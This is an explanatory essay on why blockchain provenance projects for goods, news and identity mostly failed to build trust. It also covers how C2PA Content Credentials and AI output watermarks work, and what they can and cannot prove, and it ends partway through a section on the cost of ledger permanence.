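# Why Blockchain Provenance Schemes Failed to Build Trust, and What AI Content Credentials Can Learn

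## What a provenance system records and what it can prove

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a thing or a file. People who did not see something being made, and can't tell where it came from by looking at it, rely on what someone else wrote down. A shopper might rely on an importer's invoices to confirm that a bag of coffee came from the single Ethiopian cooperative named on its label. A reader might rely on a picture agency's caption to learn where a news photo of a flooded street was taken, and an employer might rely on a university registrar's files to check a diploma.

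They also rely on whoever keeps those files. *Blockchain and Economic Development* (Pisa and Juden, 2017), a Center for Global Development paper, describes how villagers judge one another through their many relationships, while people who deal with strangers pay banks, card companies and state registries to vouch for them. These intermediaries charge fees, work slowly, hold large amounts of sensitive data that hackers can target, and are not always trustworthy. A blockchain seemed to make vouching possible without an intermediary, which is why The Economist called it a "trust machine" in 2015. From about 2016, companies, newsrooms and governments tried to record the history of goods, news and identities on blockchains. Most of these projects closed, never got past the pilot stage or stopped using a blockchain.

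Since 2021 a second family of provenance systems has spread. It consists of Content Credentials, which are signed labels that travel with a photo, video or document and follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and invisible watermarks in the output of AI systems. According to *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, Google had put its SynthID watermark into over 100 billion items by May 2026. This second family shares most of its working parts with the first.

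### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any size. The common method SHA-256 turns a single digit or a whole film into 64 characters. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, gives the hashes of the digits 1 and 2, which begin 6b86b273 and d4735e3a. Nobody could tell from these hashes that the inputs were consecutive numbers. It is also impractical to work back from a hash to the data, or to make up different data that fits a given hash. Finding any two inputs that share a SHA-256 hash would take a computer about 2^128 attempts. Yaga and colleagues calculate that this would have taken the entire Bitcoin network some 36 trillion years at its 2015 speed.

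A newspaper that records the hash of a photo today can show next year that a copy is identical, bit for bit. But saving the photo at a slightly smaller size produces a completely different hash, even if no viewer can see the change. The newspaper also has to keep the hash somewhere secure, because a forger who can change it can replace the photo and the hash together.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer's software generates two linked keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone can have. To sign a file, the software hashes it and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can check that they match. If a forger changes the file, the check fails, and the forger can't produce a new signature that matches without the private key.

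A successful check proves only that somebody with access to that private key signed exactly this data. Anyone can generate a pair of keys in a second and call them "Reuters". One user may hold many keys, and blockchain software cannot connect any of them to a real person. Yaga and colleagues point out that people often hear "public key" and mistakenly assume that a blockchain handles identity.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named organization or product. The signer is a certificate authority, usually a company that checks who its applicants are. C2PA (2025) notes that web browsers and PDF signatures have used the same type of certificate, known as X.509, for decades. A reader who wants to know whose key was used still depends on how carefully the authority checked. Every checking program therefore needs a list of authorities that it accepts, and authorities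 need a way to withdraw a certificate after a theft or a mistake.

### Blockchains, public and permissioned

A blockchain is a list of records that several parties keep in identical copies. Users sign their entries, the software groups the entries into blocks, and every block contains the hash of the block before it. The parties agree on each new block through a set of rules called the consensus mechanism. If someone alters an old entry, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the value in the next block. To hide the change, the forger has to rebuild every later block and get the other parties to adopt the result.

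On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, anyone may read the list, submit entries and try to publish the next block. Bitcoin deters cheating by making publication expensive. Computers race to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of electricity, and anyone who wants to rewrite past entries has to outspend the rest of the network. On a permissioned blockchain, an owner or a group of companies decides who may publish blocks, and often who may read them. The members know one another and can sue one another, so they can do without the puzzle. Yaga and colleagues compare the two kinds of blockchain to the public internet and a corporate intranet.

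Most business pilots used permissioned blockchains, which offer a weaker guarantee than the word "immutable" suggests because the members who run the network can agree to replace any number of old blocks. Some projects tried to get around this with a hybrid that Pisa and Juden describe, keeping the data on a private ledger and putting only hashes of it on a public one. The public chain then establishes that the data existed at a certain time.

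### Content Credentials

C2PA grew out of two earlier efforts. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote provenance technology, according to a guide for publishers from IPTC, the news industry's standards body (IPTC, 2026). Project Origin, a collaboration between the BBC and Microsoft, aimed to let viewers check that a clip came from the broadcaster and had not been tampered with on the way. A Microsoft Research team under Eric Horvitz had built a prototype for this, according to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The two efforts merged into C2PA in 2021 under the Linux Foundation, and the coalition published version 1.0 of its standard that December. By July 2026 IPTC counted over 400 members besides a steering committee that included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The method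 for certifying genuine news had by then also become a way to label what AI systems produce.

The standard's basic unit is the manifest, a signed block of data that usually sits inside the file. It has three parts:

- The assertions are single statements about the file, for example the camera model, the place, a crop or the use of AI. C2PA defines 20 standard ones and lets others add their own. Every manifest must contain at least two, a record of actions such as "created" or "edited" and a hash that ties the manifest to this exact file.
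- The claim lists the assertions and connects them to the signer.
- The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

The claim holds a hash of each assertion, and one of the assertions holds the hash of the picture, so a single signature on the claim covers everything. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches its hash. If someone changes the stated camera model, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they rewrite the claim to fit, it no longer matches the signature. A manifest may also carry a time stamp from an independent service, which lets a checking program accept the signature after the signer's certificate has expired. When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one in the file's history.

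In the current C2PA standard, the signer is the camera or the software, not the photographer or newspaper that most people would expect. C2PA made this change with version 2.0 in January 2024, and titled one slide of a presentation for the web standards body W3C "The How not the Who" (C2PA, 2024). A newspaper that wants its own name in the manifest adds an identity assertion, an optional statement that it signs separately with a second certificate. A reader who sees a valid credential on a news photo may therefore learn which program exported the file but not who published it.

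A provenance system doesn't need a blockchain. C2PA says it does without one because of complexity, environmental concerns and poor scaling, though its standard allows people to store credentials on a ledger and some members have built systems that do.

### Watermarks in AI output

Many websites re-encode the pictures that users upload and drop the attached manifest in the process. A watermark, by contrast, is part of the content itself. An encoder alters the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later looks for the alteration. For AI output, the developer adds the watermark during generation or just afterwards, before the user receives the content. The decoder's result is a statistical judgment, so it can miss a watermark or detect one that isn't there.

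*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system when it had marked over ten billion images and video frames and only selected testers could use the checking service. That restriction has since loosened. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) presented a public checking tool in May and said that OpenAI's images would carry SynthID alongside Content Credentials. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July. According to its developer guide, *Content provenance*, an image with a negative result may still have come from OpenAI if someone stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, if an old model made it, or if it predates the scheme. It may also have come from another company's AI, which the tool does not look for.

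A watermark can hold very little data, often just the pattern or a reference number. C2PA lets a checking program use that number to find the full manifest in an online repository when the copy in the file is gone.

### One photograph in each system

Suppose a photographer for a local paper takes the picture of the flooded street, and the picture desk crops it before publication. The systems would treat the picture as follows.

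| System | What it stores | Where | Who can write | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Hash of the photo, caption, date | Identical copies on many computers | Anyone with a pair of keys | Anyone |
| Permissioned blockchain | Hash of the photo, caption, date | Copies among the members | Members | Members and anyone they admit |
| Content Credentials | Signed manifest with the file's hash, capture details and edits | Inside the file, sometimes also in an online repository | Cameras and programs with a signing certificate | Anyone with a validator, the software that checks manifests |
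| AI watermark | A faint pattern, sometimes a reference number | In the pixels | The AI developer who runs the encoder | Whoever the developer lets use the detector |

The cropped file has a new hash, so it no longer matches the ledger entry or the manifest. On a ledger, somebody at the newspaper has to make a second entry and link it to the first. With Content Credentials, an editing program that supports the standard can record the crop automatically. If the program doesn't support it, the history has a gap until a supporting program signs the file again. C2PA holds that whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the crop.

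A camera picture has no watermark. Watermarks matter here only if someone asks an AI system to generate a picture of a flooded street or add water to a picture of a dry one. Failing to detect a watermark does not prove that the flood took place.

### Four meanings of trust

When people promise that a provenance system will create trust, they may mean that nobody has altered the record, that the named party signed it, that what it says is true, or that readers believe it.

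When an employer checks a digital diploma, a matching hash and valid signature are very strong evidence that nobody has altered the document since it was signed. The signer's identity is less certain. The certificate links the signing key to a university's name, but the employer has to trust that the certificate authority checked the name and that nobody has stolen the key. A diploma mill can also hold a valid certificate in its own name, so people and institutions still have to judge whether the issuer is legitimate.

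Signatures do not establish that a record is true. A registrar who takes a bribe or types the wrong grade can still produce a valid signature. The cooperative's signed record for a sack of coffee stays intact when a warehouse worker refills the sack with cheaper beans. Yaga and colleagues describe this for blockchains as the oracle problem, in which a ledger can take in data from people and sensors but may have no way to determine whether the data match events in the world. They add that every digital system has the same weakness. In the photo example, the camera would sign a staged scene as readily as a real one. C2PA acknowledges in its own explainer that provenance information alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". Young and colleagues make trust depend on the signer's reputation, so a valid credential deserves as much confidence as the reader has in whoever signed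 it.

Whether people believe the credentials is a separate question. According to IPTC, as of July 2026 most people saw no credentials unless they had installed a browser extension or used a site such as LinkedIn that puts a small "cr" pin on the image. People who see the pin can mistake it for a guarantee that the image is true. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal attacks," in which someone manipulates the signals so that a real picture looks synthetic or a synthetic one looks real.

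Even the parts of a provenance system that cryptography handles best depend on how engineers implement them, and experts disagree about how well C2PA does this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper by Alan Sherman and colleagues, argues that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. IPTC acknowledges flaws in early versions of the standard but holds that later ones have dealt with them, for instance by requiring secure time stamps. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary camera working offline cannot deliver high-confidence results without special secure hardware. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so this conclusion goes against its interest and deserves some weight.

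For a record to change what a stranger believes, five conditions have to be met in turn. In the coffee example, someone at the cooperative has to enter the right facts about the harvest. Something, perhaps a seal or a printed code, has to tie that entry to one particular sack. The keys that sign the entry have to stay with the people authorized to use them. The exporter, shipper, roaster and shop all have to adopt the system, because a record that stops at the port is of little use to a shopper. Finally, the shopper has to read and understand the result while busy buying other things.

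## What the blockchain pilots promised and how they ended

Early blockchain projects tended to present trust as a property of the technology, and few presented it as also depending on a seal, an honest warehouse and an attentive shopper. The UN Development Programme and a company called Blockchain wrote in a report that people could work together because "trust is no longer an issue". In October 2018, FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* picked out that line as typical of the field. IBM made a commercial version of the same promise for its Food Trust network, which was supposed to reduce waste, fraud and recalls and win customers. Its sales page cited a survey in which 94% of consumers said they would be more loyal to a brand that offered complete transparency.

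It takes some care to establish what became of these projects, because companies announce launches more loudly than endings. Four outcomes cover most cases:

- Closed: the operator shut the service down, ran out of money or let it go silent.
- Stayed a pilot: people tested the system, or used a limited version, but it never became routine in the trade it was meant for.
- Continued without the ledger: the operator kept the product or the customers and moved the records to something simpler.
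- Still running: people use the ledger in their ordinary business.

The table gives the last clear status of twelve well-known projects. "Start" means the year the project began or its owners announced it.

| Project | Field | Start | Promise | Last clear status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradeLens (Maersk and IBM) | Shipping | 2018 | One shared record of each container's journey | Closed in early 2023 |
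| IBM Food Trust | Food | 2018 | Trace food from grower to store | Off sale since May 2025 |
| Everledger | Diamonds, later batteries and art | 2015 | A digital history for each valuable object | Ran out of money in 2023 |
| Tracr (De Beers) | Diamonds | 2018 | Follow each stone from the mine | Still running in 2026 |
| Civil | News | 2017 | A register of trustworthy newsrooms | Closed in 2020 |
| Po.et | News and other writing | 2017 | Time-stamped proof of authorship | Silent since about 2019 |
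| KodakOne | Photography | 2018 | Register pictures and find unlicensed copies | Stayed a pilot |
| ANSAcheck | News | 2020 | Confirm that a story came from the agency ANSA | Live in 2020, current use uncertain |
| Verify (Fox) | News | 2023 | Confirm that Fox published an article or picture | Public test version in 2024, current use uncertain |
| Sovrin | Identity | 2016 | An identity network that no company owns | Closing of main network planned for March 2025 |
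| uPort | Identity | 2016 | A personal identity wallet on Ethereum | Replaced by successor projects in 2021 |
| ION (Microsoft) | Identity | 2019 | Identifiers anchored to Bitcoin | Microsoft's identity service continued without it |

Only Tracr has clear evidence of large-scale use in 2026.

### Goods

TradeLens was probably the most prominent of the supply-chain projects. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and IBM wanted carriers, ports and customs offices to share one record of every container. They shut it down in early 2023, when it still had not reached commercial scale.

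IBM's other flagship, Food Trust, grew out of a 2016 trial in which Walmart traced pork in China and mangoes in the US. IBM launched it as a product in October 2018, according to Food Safety Magazine's *IBM Launches Blockchain Food Traceability Platform* (2018). Business Reporter's *Blockchain*, a 2025 trade article, reports that the Walmart project eventually covered just over 25 products from five suppliers, out of more than 120,000 products in the chain's stores, though the count of 25 may be several years old. The headline of PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice* suggests that the project had stopped growing by the time the article was published.

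IBM stopped selling the Supply Chain Intelligence Suite, the package that included Food Trust, on May 14, 2025. Existing customers keep technical support until their contract ends or IBM withdraws the service. Food Trust has not fully shut down, but new customers cannot buy it, which is a problem for a network whose value depends on more companies joining.

Everledger began in 2015 with digital records for diamonds and gems and later expanded to art, other luxury goods and batteries. It raised at least $27 million, some of it from the Australian government, according to the jewelry magazine JCK. Ledger Insights' *ESG, blockchain traceability startup Everledger goes bust* reports that the company received only £1.6 million of its last funding deal, a £5.7 million round in November 2022. The rest depended on conditions for early 2023 and never came. The Australian subsidiary went into administration,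 a form of insolvency that a company can survive, while the British subsidiary began winding up. Leanne Kemp, the founder, hoped to restructure. When Jeweller published *Everledger collapse*, the administrators had postponed a second creditors' meeting to June 28, 2023, and the company's future was still undecided.

Tracr, which also tracks diamonds, has had a very different history. De Beers, the world's largest diamond producer by value, started it as a research project in 2018 and launched it at scale in May 2022. Mining Weekly (2022) reported that De Beers had by then registered a quarter of its production by value in that year's first three sales rounds. Four years later the share was about two-thirds, with more than five million rough stones on the platform, according to a joint announcement by De Beers and the Gemological Institute of America (GIA, 2026), which grades diamonds for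 the trade. GIA agreed in May 2026 to buy 30% of Tracr as a step towards making the platform independent of De Beers. The registration figures come from the owners and don't show how many jewelers or buyers ever looked at a record.

Banks built similar networks for trade documents, which don't track goods but also depend on a record shared by rival firms. Twelve European banks and IBM set up we.trade, which lasted five years. In early 2023, Marco Polo became the sixth of these trade-finance networks to fail, by Business Reporter's count. Contour digitized letters of credit, which exporters use when they don't trust a buyer to pay. When its funding ran out, the Hong Kong company Xalts bought it, kept the trade-finance product and connected customers through ordinary software interfaces. Xalts now uses a blockchain only where it sees a business reason.

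### News and pictures

Civil was the most ambitious of the media projects. Matthew Iles founded it with money from ConsenSys, a company that builds software on the Ethereum blockchain. Newsrooms would agree to a common constitution, and holders of Civil's tokens, tradable units recorded on the blockchain, could challenge a newsroom that broke the rules and vote it out. Civil also made a tool that let publishers record signed articles on Ethereum. Its first token sale, in the fall of 2018, raised about $1.4 million of the $8 million it needed, mostly from ConsenSys, so Civil refunded the buyers. It tried again in 2019 and closed in June 2020, though The Colorado Sun, a news site it had helped to start, kept publishing.

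Po.et raised about $10 million by selling tokens in 2017. Writers and publishers could submit the details of a work, and Po.et would add a time-stamped entry that it anchored to the Bitcoin blockchain. Jarrod Dicker left his job as a vice president at The Washington Post in early 2018 to run the company. He was back at the newspaper in 2019, and Po.et then went quiet. Its time stamps could show only who had registered a text first, so a plagiarist who registered before the author would get the earlier stamp.

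Kodak announced KodakOne in January 2018, and its share price more than tripled within days. The company had licensed its name to WENN Digital, which planned to register photographers' pictures on a blockchain, search the web for unlicensed copies and pay photographers in a new currency, KodakCoin. The currency sale was due at the end of the month, but WENN Digital postponed it to check whether investors were eligible. A trial version of the copyright service followed, but the service never became a normal way to license pictures.

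ANSA, Italy's main news agency, made a more modest promise when it launched ANSAcheck with the accounting firm EY in April 2020. The system recorded ANSA's stories on Ethereum, and a badge beside each one let readers look up the entry. Readers could confirm that a story with ANSA's name on it had come from ANSA, a check that hashes and signatures can perform, but the system did not rate anyone's journalism. Because ANSA wrote the stories and made the entries itself, it didn't need to persuade other companies to supply data.

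Fox Corporation opened a similar tool, Verify, to the public in January 2024 after several months of internal use. It ran on Polygon, a blockchain linked to Ethereum. By launch, Fox had signed tens of thousands of its articles and pictures, and readers could submit a link or an image to check whether Fox had registered it. Fox also hoped that AI companies would use the records when they licensed its journalism. C2PA had already published its standard, so Verify was competing with a way to sign news without a blockchain. The New York Times had tested a blockchain prototype for news photos in 2019 but hadn't turned it into a product.

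### Identity

The identity projects tried to connect keys to people. Each combined a wallet app, or software for building one, with identifiers anchored to a ledger. The Sovrin Foundation, a nonprofit, ran a dedicated ledger and told its users that the main network would probably shut down by the end of March 2025. ConsenSys developed uPort, which the Swiss city of Zug used in a 2017 trial of digital resident IDs. In 2021, ConsenSys replaced uPort with Serto and Veramo.

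Microsoft helped build ION, which anchors identifiers to Bitcoin, and launched it in 2021. Microsoft's commercial service for digital credentials later dropped ION in favor of identifiers that an organization publishes at its own web address. A verifier now gets the issuer's public key from the issuer's website, which requires trusting the web's existing system of names and certificates.

### What the counts found

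The twelve projects in the table can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because projects often become famous by raising a lot of money or by collapsing. *An Analysis of Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains Between 2010 and 2020* has the largest count, 271 supply-chain projects that Vadgama and Tasca (2021) collected in May and June 2020 from company websites, news articles and industry databases. Two-thirds involved tracing products, and 57% had started in 2017 or 2018, around the peak of the cryptocurrency boom.

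The researchers classed 23% of the projects as market-ready, 67% as in development and 10% as inactive. A product could count as market-ready if a start-up had put it on sale, even if nobody had bought it. The researchers counted a project as inactive only if they had confirmation that its owners had abandoned it, or signs such as a dead website or a year without updates. A project that had started in 2019 could therefore hardly have qualified. The count also came too early to include several of the big closures, such as those of TradeLens and Everledger, which were both still operating in June 2020.

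Vadgama and Tasca report that 28% of the projects still in development dated from 2014 to 2017. That is about 50 projects that were still developing or testing their idea at least two and a half years after they started. The researchers suggest that some of these were simply complicated. They also suspect that some organizations kept a project officially alive to avoid admitting failure or to have something to market later.

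A smaller review from 2018 became better known, partly because Vota (2018) reported it in *Blockchain Use Case Failure* under the subtitle "43 Projects and Zero Impact Found". John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who work on monitoring and evaluating aid programs, searched the internet and found 43 uses of blockchain in international development, but no documentation of the results that the projects' promoters had announced. They asked several blockchain firms for data by email, by phone and in person, and none would share any.

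Burg objected in the comments that other people had distorted the message. He wrote that the three had wanted to show how to fill gaps in knowledge when planning a project, not to debunk anything. Another reader proposed "Zero Impact Measured" as a more accurate title, which seems right. Most of the projects can't have been more than a few years old, so the lack of documented results was only weak evidence that they didn't work, and better evidence that promoters were announcing results they could not or would not show. Two months earlier, FinDev Gateway had complained that start-ups publicized successful pilots but often gave no figures, and had urged aid organizations to require an evaluation plan before a pilot began.

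A later review, Frontier Tech Hub's *Blockchain for International Development and Humanitarian Use Cases* (2023), is much more favorable. The hub, which the British foreign ministry sponsors to test new technology in aid work, commissioned a firm called Impact Plus to study 15 pilots, nine of which the hub had funded itself. The researchers read project documents, interviewed staff and surveyed the teams. They report "compelling evidence" that trust is the main benefit of using a blockchain, and their table lists trust among the top benefits of all 15 pilots.

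The survey covered six projects that used a blockchain, and trust scored an average of 1.5 on its scale of 0 to 2, level with speed. These scores show what project teams valued, and the researchers acknowledge that their ranking is subjective. Nobody measured whether farmers, refugees or donors trusted anything more than before. The review also credits an aid project in Venezuela with saving money through blockchain, but according to its methods appendix, what appears to be the same project did not use a blockchain in the end.

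The review's accounts of individual pilots are more useful than its rankings. In the Indian state of Karnataka, officials let a land-records project die through inaction. A scheme to certify payments to miners started quickly in Rwanda but ran into difficulty in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the financial institutions and local partners knew little about blockchain. It then moved to Burkina Faso. A system for spotting duplicate aid payments struggled in Nigeria but succeeded in Syria, where Mercy Corps and other leading agencies fully supported it. When the researchers designed the study, few if any of the 15 pilots had progressed beyond the early steps of scaling up.

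Inbound Logistics' *Blockchain Pilots Aren’t Landing* reports that Gartner, a market research firm, predicted 80% of supply-chain blockchain initiatives would remain at the pilot stage through 2022. Gartner said companies had copied their designs from banking and insurance, where everything is already digital, while a supply chain first has to capture events that happen to physical products, packaging and vehicles. Nobody seems to have published a later count that would test the forecast. In the 2020 figures, a similar 77% of projects were either in development or inactive, but this can't confirm a forecast about 2022, and some of the "market-ready" projects may have had no users.

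The Spark! Living Lab, funded by the Dutch Research Council, brought academics and logistics companies together in late 2019 to try out blockchain ideas. Kromes, Li and colleagues report in *Fear of Missing Out* (2024) that the lab developed many use cases, but only one proof of concept reached testing in practice. They first blamed the pandemic, which had left companies with little money for experiments, and then wondered whether this was the whole explanation.

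Kromes and colleagues put 50 questions to 18 people from supply-chain and logistics companies. Half agreed that their company would miss a potential competitive advantage if it did not invest in blockchain, but only a third of the companies knew the technology's main features. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the answers fit a pattern in which companies joined pilots because they worried about being left behind. That worry is a better reason to start a trial than to pay for a permanent system.

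### Whether "failed" is the right word

About half of new American businesses close within five years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. By that standard, the closures of we.trade after five years and Everledger after about eight were not unusual. A list of closed blockchain companies proves little without a comparable list of closed software companies from the same years.

But a provenance service has to last longer than an ordinary start-up to be useful. A diamond registry's records should still be available when the owner's grandchildren sell the ring, and a diploma registry should last as long as a career. Many of these projects advertised permanence as their main advantage. When the members of a permissioned network switch off their computers, the shared record is lost unless somebody has kept a copy. On a public blockchain the hashes survive, but they are of little use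 to a buyer if the company that held the matching documents has disappeared.

Closures are also easier to count than quiet successes. A company that traces its own parts on a ledger may see no reason to issue a press release, and Vadgama and Tasca searched only English-language sources, which probably left out many projects in China. But vendors have good reason to advertise successes and can describe a product as live when nobody uses it, which biases the count the other way. It's hard to say which bias is larger, though a provenance system meant to reassure the public can't do so unless the public knows about it.

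Researchers also disagree about whether "failed" is the right word. According to Business Reporter, Michael Lustenberger and Florian Spychiger called their paper on supply chains "An Unfulfilled Promise" and attributed the trouble more to organization and cooperation than to the technology. Carl Wegner, Contour's chief executive, also says the blockchain software was "the easy part". Kim and Yao (2023) considered the initial success minimal but thought the technology might be ready for a resurgence. *Blockchain in supply chains*, a more recent chapter, describes the real-world impact as uneven and the promise as still unfolding.

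"Failed" seems a fair description of the claim that made the projects famous, that a shared ledger would lead strangers across a whole industry to trust goods, news or credentials. None of the counts found evidence that this happened. It is a less fair description of the software, which often worked, and of trials from which a company learned not to build something.

### What the survivors have in common

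Vadgama and Tasca suggest that a blockchain is easier to introduce when a dominant company can press its partners to join. As evidence, they cite that 36% of projects on Hyperledger, a family of permissioned blockchain software that large companies favored, were market-ready, compared with 21% on the public Ethereum blockchain. Their other figures fit the idea less well, since 29% of start-ups' projects were market-ready but only 17% of public companies' projects were. Age may explain some of this gap, because every project from 2014 and 2015 belonged to a start-up and had more time to mature.

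The two diamond projects make a better comparison, because both recorded stones on a blockchain and worked with GIA. De Beers owns mines, so it can register stones as they are mined, and since January 2025 it has registered every new rough diamond of one carat or more. It could pay for years of development out of its main business. Everledger owned no mines and depended on investors to cover its costs until enough other companies used its service. It became insolvent when one payment didn't arrive.

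The UN World Food Programme's Building Blocks, which managed food aid for refugees in Jordan, was a similar case. Frontier Tech Hub still cited it as a practical example in 2023. According to Vota, David Gerard, a writer critical of blockchain, examined the system and found that the World Food Programme was the only organization on it, which made it four redundant copies of a database. ANSAcheck and Verify also had a single owner each, which created both the content and the record, although it's uncertain how much either is still in use.

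Two clear survivors and two doubtful ones are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a ledger lasts longer when one organization controls the first entry and has its own reason to keep paying. That is nearly the opposite of the original idea, in which many parties who didn't trust one another would share the work. De Beers has a strong reason to keep paying, because laboratories now grow diamonds that look virtually identical to mined ones at a fraction of the price, as The Next Web's *De Beers weaponises blockchain to fight lab-grown diamonds* describes. A record that starts at the mine helps De Beers justify charging more for its stones. GIA's purchase will test whether Tracr can also attract rival producers, who would be adding their diamonds to a platform in which De Beers still has a large stake.

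## What the shared ledger added beyond a signed database

De Beers makes the first entry for each of its diamonds and pays for the system, so it could keep the same records in an ordinary database and sign each one. A shared ledger is worth its extra cost only if it does something that a signed database doesn't.

Suppose a warehouse company signs receipts for the Ethiopian cooperative's coffee. On Monday it signs a receipt giving sack 41 to a roaster in Hamburg, and on Tuesday it signs one giving the same sack to a roaster in Oslo. Both signatures are valid, and the dates don't prove who bought first because the warehouse can backdate or delete receipts. It can also show each roaster a list that omits the other's receipt, which cryptographers call equivocation. A shared ledger gives every member the same list of entries in the same order, so the roaster in Oslo would see the Hamburg receipt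 listed before its own.

Many provenance records don't need this protection. An employer checking a diploma needs the university's signature and an up-to-date list of withdrawn diplomas, but doesn't need to know the order in which the university signed its diplomas. Order matters for things an owner can sell or pledge only once, and for disputes over who was first.

### How validators agree

The computers that decide what goes on a permissioned ledger are its validators. Some of them may crash, and some may lie. Under a common rule that Kromes and colleagues describe, a block counts as valid once more than two-thirds of the participants accept it. A widely used voting method, practical Byzantine fault tolerance, works roughly like this with four validators, A, B, C and D:

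1. A member sends in a signed entry. The validator whose turn it is to lead, say A, puts it into a proposed block and sends the block to the others.
2. B, C and D check the block, and each tells all the others which block it received. If A sent different blocks to different validators, this is where they find out.
3. A validator that counts three of the four behind the same block, itself included, announces that it is ready to commit.
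4. A validator that counts three such announcements adds the block to its copy for good.

If A sends nothing, the others vote to replace it as leader.

A system with n validators can tolerate f dishonest ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. The dishonest ones may never answer, so the rest have to act on n − f votes. Any two groups of n − f validators have at least n − 2f members in common. An honest validator never votes for two conflicting blocks, so two such blocks can't both be approved if the groups share at least one honest member. To guarantee that, n − 2f must be larger than f, so n must be larger than 3f.

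A group of four validators can tolerate one dishonest member. The group acts on three votes, and any two sets of three validators share at least two members, so at least one honest validator is in both sets and will not vote for conflicting blocks. A group of three can't tolerate any dishonest members, because it would have to act on two votes, and two sets of two may share only the dishonest validator, who can vote for both blocks. Tolerating two dishonest validators takes a group of seven.

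This arithmetic assumes that the validators fail independently. If one cloud vendor hosts all four, a single administrator, stolen password or court order can compromise all four at once. The World Food Programme's Building Blocks had this weakness because the programme was the only organization on its ledger. Separate owners help, but Kromes and colleagues caution that consensus cannot rule out collusion among them. Even a unanimous vote does not show that the beans came from Ethiopia, because the validators see only the ledger entry.

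Microsoft ran into the hosting problem when it designed a ledger for news. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype that Eric Horvitz's group built before C2PA existed. Publishers signed a manifest for each video or picture and registered its hash on a permissioned ledger, which a consortium of media companies would govern by voting on new users and changes to the code. The team expected one operator, such as Microsoft's own Azure cloud, to run the machines. The ledger's agreement method, Raft, copes with computers that crash but not with computers that send false messages. To protect against the operator, the design relied on special processors that hide a program's data even from the machine's owner. That may well be good engineering, but it requires publishers to trust the chip maker, whereas blockchain had promised that rivals would keep one another honest.

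### The mango trace

The best-known evidence for a shared ledger comes from Walmart. Frank Yiannas, then its vice president for food safety, asked his team to find out which farm a packet of store-bought sliced mangoes came from. The team needed almost seven days of phoning and emailing distributors and suppliers. After a pilot with IBM on Hyperledger Fabric, a trace took 2.2 seconds, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain* (2019).

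The old method was slow because each company in the food trade keeps track of only its immediate supplier and immediate customer, an approach that *Food Traceability on Blockchain* (Kamath, 2018) describes as "one up, one down". An investigator has to go through the paperwork one company at a time, and any error causes further delay. During a 2017 salmonella outbreak in the US, which had made 173 people ill by mid-August, officials needed almost three weeks to trace the papayas responsible to a single farm in Mexico.

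Walmart and IBM changed several things at once. They worked with GS1, the organization behind barcode standards, to decide which data to collect. Kamath lists the compulsory fields as lot number, pack date, quantity shipped, unit of measure, purchase order number and shipment identifiers. Suppliers put new labels on their goods and uploaded the data through a web page. The data needed to trace a packet of mangoes was therefore in one place and one format before anyone asked for it.

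So assembling the records took seven days, and looking them up afterwards took 2.2 seconds. An ordinary database could do the same lookup, probably faster, because agreement among validators adds work when someone writes an entry and doesn't speed up reading. A fair test would also have timed the lookup with the same uploads in a central database. Neither account reports such a test, and neither is neutral. LF Decentralized Trust promotes the software that Walmart used, and IBM was a paying member of the Blockchain Research Institute, which funded Kamath. Yiannas advises other companies to "have your soundbite" and offers the mango figures as his own example.

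In *Beyond the hype*, Markus and Buijs (2022) tried to separate, across the whole field, the effects of a blockchain's own features from those of the work that surrounds a blockchain project. The features are the shared permanent ledger and the programs that run automatically on it, while the surrounding work includes mapping processes, digitizing paper and analyzing data. Of the 333 papers they started with, only eight explained even partly how the blockchain had affected a supply chain's performance. Those eight covered 24 cases, to which they added four Dutch projects, interviewing users and suppliers.

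One of the eight papers reported that the time for trade-finance transactions fell from ten days to under three hours, a gain Markus and Buijs attribute to replacing paper. For the 14 of 24 cases that were about food, the papers didn't give enough detail to tell which part of the project had helped. Markus and Buijs do credit the shared ledger with better dependability, meaning that companies got reliable information when they needed it. They also credit the automatic programs with cutting a manufacturer's order approvals, which had taken two to four days, to under a minute. That second claim seems too generous, because ordinary order-handling software can also apply fixed rules.

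One of the Dutch projects, at an adhesives maker, shows that the ledger's special features may matter little in practice. Managers could see whose mistake had led to a rejected batch, and auditors had a tamperproof trail to follow. But the whole system ran within one company, so it didn't need a ledger to keep rivals honest.

The remaining argument for the ledger is that it persuaded companies to share data at all. Yiannas says that Walmart's earlier traceability systems "never scaled" and blames their central databases. That theory is reasonable, and Kroger, a direct competitor, did join the group that continued the work, but Food Trust didn't scale either.

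### What permanence costs

Suppose a clerk at the cooperative types 600 kilos instead of 60. In a signed database, the clerk can change the number and sign the record again, and the mistake disappears. On a shared ledger, the wrong entry stays, and the clerk can only add a later entry that corrects it, as bookkeepers do. Auditors like this because nobody can quietly change a figure. Everyone else has to check for later corrections, because a buyer who sees only the first entry will believe the figure of 600 kilos.

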